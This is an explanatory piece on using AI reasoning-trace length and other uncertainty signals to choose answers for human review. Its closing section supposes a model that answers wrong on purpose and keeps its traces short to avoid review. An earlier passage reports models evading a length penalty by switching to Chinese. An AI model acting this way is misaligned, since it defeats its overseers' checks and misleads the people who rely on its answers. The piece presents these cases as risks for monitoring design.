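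To fit a sequential sampling model to reasoning traces, a researcher would need many attempts at each question, a token limit that the AI model rarely reaches, and a separate estimate of how much text follows the decision. The fitted model should then predict data it was not fitted to. For example, the researcher could estimate drift rates at one effort setting, then change only the boundary to predict the lengths and errors at another. If every question needed a new drift rate at the new setting, the boundary alone would not explain the difference between settings, contrary to the theory.

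## A worked case: sending long-reasoned answers to human review

A team can use trace length as a warning without knowing what happens inside a trace. But it does need to know how well length separates wrong answers from right ones and how common wrong answers are. A length threshold that helps when 30% of answers are wrong can be almost useless when 90% are.

### The review queue in numbers

The numbers in this example are assumed. A model answers 10,000 questions, and the team sends the answers with long traces to human reviewers. The logarithm of trace length is normally distributed for both right and wrong answers, with the same standard deviation but a higher mean for wrong answers. Trace length distinguishes wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.75, so the two means are √2·Φ⁻¹(0.75), or about 0.95, standard deviations apart, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal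 cumulative distribution function.

The team chooses a threshold that flags 20% of the right answers, which is 0.84 standard deviations above their mean. The share of wrong answers above the threshold is then Φ(0.95 − 0.84), or 54%. With an AUROC of 0.55, the distributions for right and wrong answers nearly coincide, and the same rule flags only 25% of the wrong answers.

| AUROC | Error rate | Answers flagged | Errors found | Flagged answers that are wrong | Unflagged answers that are wrong |
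|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 5% | 2,172 | 272 | 12.5% | 3% |
| 0.75 | 30% | 3,034 | 1,634 | 54% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 90% | 5,102 | 4,902 | 96% | 84% |
| 0.55 | 5% | 2,027 | 127 | 6% | 5% |
| 0.55 | 30% | 2,160 | 760 | 35% | 29% |
| 0.55 | 90% | 2,480 | 2,280 | 92% | 89% |

With an AUROC of 0.75 and an error rate of 5%, reviewers read eight answers for each error they find. They find 272 errors, compared with about 109 if they read the same number of answers chosen at random. At an error rate of 30%, more than half of the flagged answers are wrong, but one in five of the answers that pass is also wrong. At 90%, reviewers find only 7% more errors than they would by choosing answers at random, and five out of six answers that pass are wrong.

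Many teams can review only a fixed number of answers. If the team in this example always reviewed the 2,000 answers with the longest reasoning, it would find 52% of the errors when 5% of all answers are wrong, 40% when 30% are wrong, and 22% when 90% are wrong. As errors become more common, each review is more likely to find one, but the team misses a larger share of them.

The table keeps the AUROC constant as the error rate changes, but on real tasks the AUROC may change too. Among the question sets that Devic and colleagues tested, length tended to be a weaker signal where models were less accurate. Yet it was a very strong signal on grid puzzles that models almost always failed. A team therefore can't work out the AUROC from the error rate.

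The example also assumes that wrong answers tend to have long traces. Suppose that at the 30% error rate, 1,000 of the 3,000 wrong answers came from problems the model abandoned early, with traces too short to flag. If the threshold still caught 54% of the other 2,000, it would catch only 36% of all errors, and 25% of the unflagged answers would be wrong instead of 20%.

### Checks before and after setting the threshold

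The AUROC should come from graded answers by the same model, on the same kind of task and at the same effort setting. Length loses much of its predictive value across benchmarks, and effort settings can change trace lengths a great deal. The estimate's precision depends mostly on the number of errors in the graded sample. If the true AUROC is 0.75, a sample of 200 answers with 10 errors has a margin of error of about 0.15. With 60 errors among the 200, the margin shrinks to about 0.07. At an error rate of 5%, the team would have to grade about 1,000 answers to get a similar margin.

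The graded sample may show that short answers need review more than long ones. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) had models extract causal links from documents and scored them on both missed and invented links. For most models, longer traces went with slightly better scores. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 in the shortest quarter of its traces and 0.58 in the longest. The correlations were small, and only two models' were statistically significant, but they gave a review team no reason to expect more errors in the longest traces on this task.

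Reviewers who see only flagged answers can't tell how many errors the threshold misses, so they should also grade a random sample of unflagged answers. In the example with 5% errors and an AUROC of 0.75, a sample of 200 unflagged answers should contain about six errors. If it contained 20, the threshold would be missing far more errors than the team had planned for.

The team also needs an estimate of difficulty that doesn't depend on length, because a short trace can come from an easy question or from one the model abandoned. Long traces can come from easy questions too. Palod and colleagues' maze model often wrote very long traces on the easiest grids. The simplest estimate is the model's success rate on similar graded questions. If the team has access to the model's activations, a probe on them could give an estimate for each question.

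Models' own ratings of effort may also help. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) asked models to rate themselves on seven scales, including effort and confidence, and tested how much each rating improved predictions of whether an answer was right, beyond what response length already predicted. Adding effort ratings raised the share of variation explained by 0.083 on both the standard and the hard questions, while adding confidence ratings raised it by 0.057 on the standard questions and 0.067 on the hard ones. Effort ratings therefore contain information that length does not, but a model that misjudges a question may also rate its effort wrongly.

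If the model usually fails on similar questions, the team should treat even short answers as unverified. In the example with 90% errors, no length threshold makes the remaining answers safe to use. The team would have to review all of them, check them in some other way or withhold them.

Responses that reach the token limit need a separate queue, because counting them as errors makes length look like a better predictor of error than it is. Althoubi recommends reporting the token limit and the share of truncated responses for each dataset, because a pooled figure can hide the datasets where the limit matters. Responses that the grader can't match to any answer option cause a similar problem. In Althoubi's data, these responses were counted as wrong and tended to be longer, which inflated the AUROC of length on multiple-choice questions, especially for the Gemma models.

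The team should repeat these measurements after every model update. Suppose the standard deviation of log length is 0.6, and an update halves the length of every trace and changes nothing else. The AUROC stays at 0.75, but the share of right answers flagged by the old threshold falls from 20% to 2%, and the share of wrong answers flagged falls from 54% to 15%. Reviewers would see a much shorter queue and might conclude that the model had improved.

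Setting the threshold at a percentile of recent trace lengths would correct for a uniform change in length. But the queue would also stay the same size if the model suddenly became much worse, so the team would still need graded samples to detect the decline.

Althoubi also found that a score moved from one model family to another can still rank answers well even when its thresholds no longer carry over. The score combined six signals to estimate the probability that each answer was right. In five of six transfers between families, its AUROC stayed between 0.806 and 0.864. But when Althoubi fitted the score on Gemma 3 and applied it to Olmo 3, the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for a score fitted on Olmo 3.

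### Length compared with other signals

Length takes the least compute to measure, but several other signals rank answers better. Pandey and colleagues compared the signals on the same answers, in one run for each of their 21 combinations of model and multiple-choice benchmark. To compute semantic entropy, their main measure of agreement, they had a model answer each question ten times, grouped the answers by meaning and measured how widely they spread across the groups.

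| Signal | What it requires | Answers per question | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace length | Token count | 1 | 0.696 |
| Semantic entropy | Repeated answers and a model to compare their meanings | 10 | 0.741 |
| Stated confidence | Changed prompt | 1 | 0.745 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | Readable trace or summary | 1 | 0.751 |
| Length plus stated confidence | Token count and changed prompt | 1 | 0.775 |
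| SelfDoubt | Readable trace or summary, and changed prompt | 1 | 0.790 |

SelfDoubt adds a model's stated confidence to its hedge-to-verify ratio, which compares expressions of doubt with phrases that signal checking. Models express doubt in different words, so the method builds separate word lists for each model from 90 ungraded traces. It collects phrases of up to three words that appear in at least nine traces, then sorts them by whether their meaning is closer to doubt or to checking.

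SelfDoubt accepts every answer whose trace contains no expressions of doubt. It accepts any other answer if its trace's combined score is above the average for the 90 calibration traces, and it sends the rest to review. This procedure accepted 71% of answers, and 89.7% of those were right, compared with about 80.5% of all answers. These figures imply that it flagged about 21% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones. The length threshold in the worked example flags nearly the same share of right answers but only 54% of wrong ones.

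Traces without expressions of doubt were right 96% of the time, but their frequency varied by model. They made up 53% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's traces, and 98% of those were right. Only seven of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 775 traces had no expressions of doubt, and four of those were right, so Pandey and colleagues turned this step off for Gemini.

They also checked the 54 apparent errors among the doubt-free traces by hand, and judged only eight to be clear mistakes by the model. The others had faulty answer keys, formatting problems or ambiguous questions. They therefore put the corrected accuracy at 99.4%. But they did not recheck the doubt-free answers marked right, some of which could have been wrong but matched a faulty key, and rechecking the other traces would probably have raised their accuracy too. The uncorrected 96% is the fairer figure to compare with the overall 80.5%.

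SelfDoubt's advantage over length plus stated confidence was small. It had the higher AUROC in 12 of the 21 runs, which could be due to chance. It did better on models that showed their full traces (0.798 compared with 0.766) and slightly worse on those that showed only summaries (0.778 compared with 0.788). If a service hides the reasoning and reports only a token count, a team can still use length plus stated confidence and would probably lose little. The team can also measure agreement between answers, but this requires the model to answer each question several times.

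Methods that follow uncertainty through a trace, such as the one Grünefeld and colleagues used, require token probabilities, which Pandey and colleagues note that commercial services do not provide for reasoning tokens. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability Is Not Enough*, avoid this by running two other models over the visible trace and counting the tokens where their predictions strongly disagree. Their confidence score starts at 95% and falls to 5% once there are ten such tokens. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 32–40 percentage points with stated confidence and 14–16 with methods based on this count. Longer traces contain more tokens on which the two models can disagree, so a team should compare the count with length alone before paying to run two more models.

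Stated confidence needs its own checks. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that standard reinforcement learning made models' stated confidence match their accuracy better on average but lowered its AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. A review queue depends on this ranking, so such training could make the queue worse even though the stated percentages are more realistic.

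Confidence can also change with the reasoning budget. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested how well models judge experts' confidence in statements about climate and health. Larger reasoning budgets made the models more overconfident. Models that could search for evidence reached 89.3% accuracy, compared with 48.7% for reasoning alone. A confidence threshold chosen with a small reasoning budget may therefore let too many answers skip review when the budget is larger.

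Agreement did much better in Althoubi's experiment than in Pandey and colleagues' experiment. With reasoning on, agreement among eight attempts had AUROCs of 0.918 and 0.939 on MATH-500 for the two Qwen3 models, compared with 0.868 and 0.865 for length. On the other four benchmarks combined, agreement scored 0.805 and 0.830. Althoubi's questions included open-ended mathematics, which allows many different wrong answers, while a multiple-choice question allows only a few.

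But attempts can agree on a wrong answer. Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem were identical. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, this happened 51% of the time with reasoning on and 38% with it off. On GPQA-Diamond, the figures were 77% and 65%. The rate was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons across model sizes and benchmarks. Althoubi cites an experiment in which semantic entropy did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.46, at detecting errors that a model repeated in every sample.

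A team could save money by measuring agreement only on answers with long traces. In the example with 5% errors, seven extra attempts at every question would take 70,000 more responses, but seven at each flagged question would take about 15,000. The proportional saving in tokens would be smaller, because flagged questions tend to produce long responses. The team would also still miss errors with short traces.

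More elaborate combinations may not be worth using. Althoubi fitted a score that used six signals, including length and agreement. On the four benchmarks not used for fitting, its average AUROC was no better than that of agreement alone. In Qwen3-8B, a more probable final answer was more likely to be right with reasoning off, but the fitted score counted higher probability as a sign of error with reasoning on.

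### Training that rewards short reasoning

Training that shortens traces can leave length as informative as before or make it much less so. If every trace shrinks by the same proportion, the team only has to reset its threshold. If training pulls right and wrong answers toward the same length, ranking answers by length becomes a worse way to find errors. In the worked example, halving the gap between the two curves without changing their spread would lower the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.63 and the share of errors caught from 54% to 36%.

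The ShorterBetter method of Yi and colleagues creates pressure of this second kind. During training, a model makes eight attempts at each problem, and the length of the shortest right answer becomes the target. If none is right, the target is the average length of the eight. The reward for each attempt is

reward = α·(1 if right, 0 if wrong) − β·|length − target|

For the 7-billion-parameter model, α was 2 and β was 0.001, so missing the target by 2,000 tokens lowered the reward as much as giving a wrong answer. Before training, this model's right and wrong answers to the same problem differed greatly in length, and the reward directly penalizes that difference.

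The method made responses 50% to 80% shorter with little overall loss of accuracy, and trace lengths moved closer to their targets. Response length still seems to differ between problems. The 7-billion-parameter model's responses to AIME problems were 7.4 times as long as its responses to MMLU questions before training and 9.3 times as long afterwards. Length may therefore still distinguish hard questions from easy ones but be less useful for comparing attempts at the same question. However, Yi and colleagues evaluated only accuracy, length and a combination of the two, so their results don't show how the AUROC of length changed.

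ShorterBetter also changed the content of the traces. On a mathematics benchmark, the share of text in which the model checked and corrected its work fell by 14 percentage points. SelfDoubt would therefore need new word lists and a new threshold after training like this.

Other designs try to preserve long reasoning on hard questions. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) argues that a standardised length penalty tends to even out response lengths across levels of difficulty. That would weaken the differences that make length useful across questions. The paper proposes a reward that changes little among long responses, to reduce the incentive to shorten reasoning on complex problems.

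*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) instead relaxes the penalty on right answers to problems the model rarely solves. In the simplest version of its formula, a right answer to a problem the model solves 10% of the time gets a tenth of the full penalty. Responses that reach the token limit always get the full penalty. This design should preserve the link between length and difficulty, and might strengthen it.

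Developers can also use length to choose training questions. In *LSPO*, Chen, Koenig and Dilkina (2025) kept questions whose average response length was in the shortest 30% or between the 65th and 95th percentiles. This raised average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks by 0.7 to 2.4 percentage points. The researchers expected training on the long group to shorten those responses, so training is most likely to change response length on the questions where length indicates the most doubt.

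The amount of shortening also affects the error rate. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) trained models with length penalties of different strengths. As average length increased, the accuracy of single answers rose and then fell, while the accuracy of each model's most common answer kept rising. Individual answers also varied more with longer reasoning. A new length penalty can therefore change how many errors enter the queue and how well agreement between attempts identifies them.

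A model can keep its accuracy on a benchmark when its reasoning is shortened and still get worse in other ways. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, found that methods for compressing reasoning often made models less safe, more prone to inventing facts or less reliable across languages. One method they designed to limit these losses cut reasoning length by 19.3%.

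Evidence on whether short traces are harder to monitor is mixed. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compared three kinds of length pressure in three reasoning models and did not always find harm. It cites an earlier experiment in which a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitoring, although the models learned to avoid the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. Chinese text has no spaces between words, so the word count was probably misleadingly low. The paper also cites toy tasks in which a length penalty made monitoring harder.

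Those experiments test whether a monitor can learn something from reading a trace, not whether long traces signal errors. There is little direct evidence on how brevity training changes the AUROC of length. Measuring the change would require only token counts and grades on the same questions before and after training.

### What developers and evaluators have said

There are few public statements about using reasoning length or effort to monitor deployed models, and most come from research papers. The clearest one linked to a developer is by Devic and colleagues, several of whom were at Apple. They call trace length a practical confidence measure and propose it as a standard baseline for reasoning models, but warn that it may work poorly where accuracy is extremely low. A 2026 workshop on uncertainty in AI agents accepted the paper. Apple's research site presents it but does not describe a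 product that uses the method.

Pandey and colleagues first described SelfDoubt as a "production-ready foundation" for estimating uncertainty. In the abstract in the conference listing, they more modestly call it a "lightweight trace-level failure diagnostic". The later wording fits the evidence better because the tests covered only multiple-choice questions.

Althoubi recommends reporting the AUROC of length alone beside that of any new confidence signal, since a signal that can't outperform length may only be measuring length, and testing signals on actual decisions, such as which answers to accept. Neither recommendation is evidence that companies already monitor their models this way, and a team that adopts a length threshold has little published experience to draw on.

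### Errors that length gives no reason to expect

In accumulator models, errors come from noisy, weak or misleading evidence. These models can describe a confident error after the fact as a decision with a strongly negative drift rate, but they don't predict which questions will mislead an AI model. A short reasoning trace on a new question therefore can't rule out a confident error.

More reasoning doesn't necessarily expose such errors. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that when models got a question wrong at every level of reasoning effort, they became more confident in their wrong answers as effort increased. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 7 percentage points for o3-mini between low and high effort, and by 2 points for Claude. The eight clear mistakes among SelfDoubt's doubt-free traces also had an average stated confidence of 98%, so length, hedging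 and stated confidence can all miss the same error.

Sequential sampling models are even less useful when an AI model gives a wrong answer on purpose. The AI model may have worked out the right answer and then written a different one, so its trace could be as short as the trace for an honest right answer. If 100 deliberately wrong answers had the same spread of lengths as right ones, the threshold in the worked example would flag 20 and pass 80. An AI model that could predict which answers people review might also keep its traces short to avoid review, and it might give the same wrong answer on repeated attempts.

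To find these errors, a team needs evidence from outside the model's reasoning. It can run code against tests, check factual claims against documents, or have reviewers grade randomly chosen answers without seeing how long the model reasoned.
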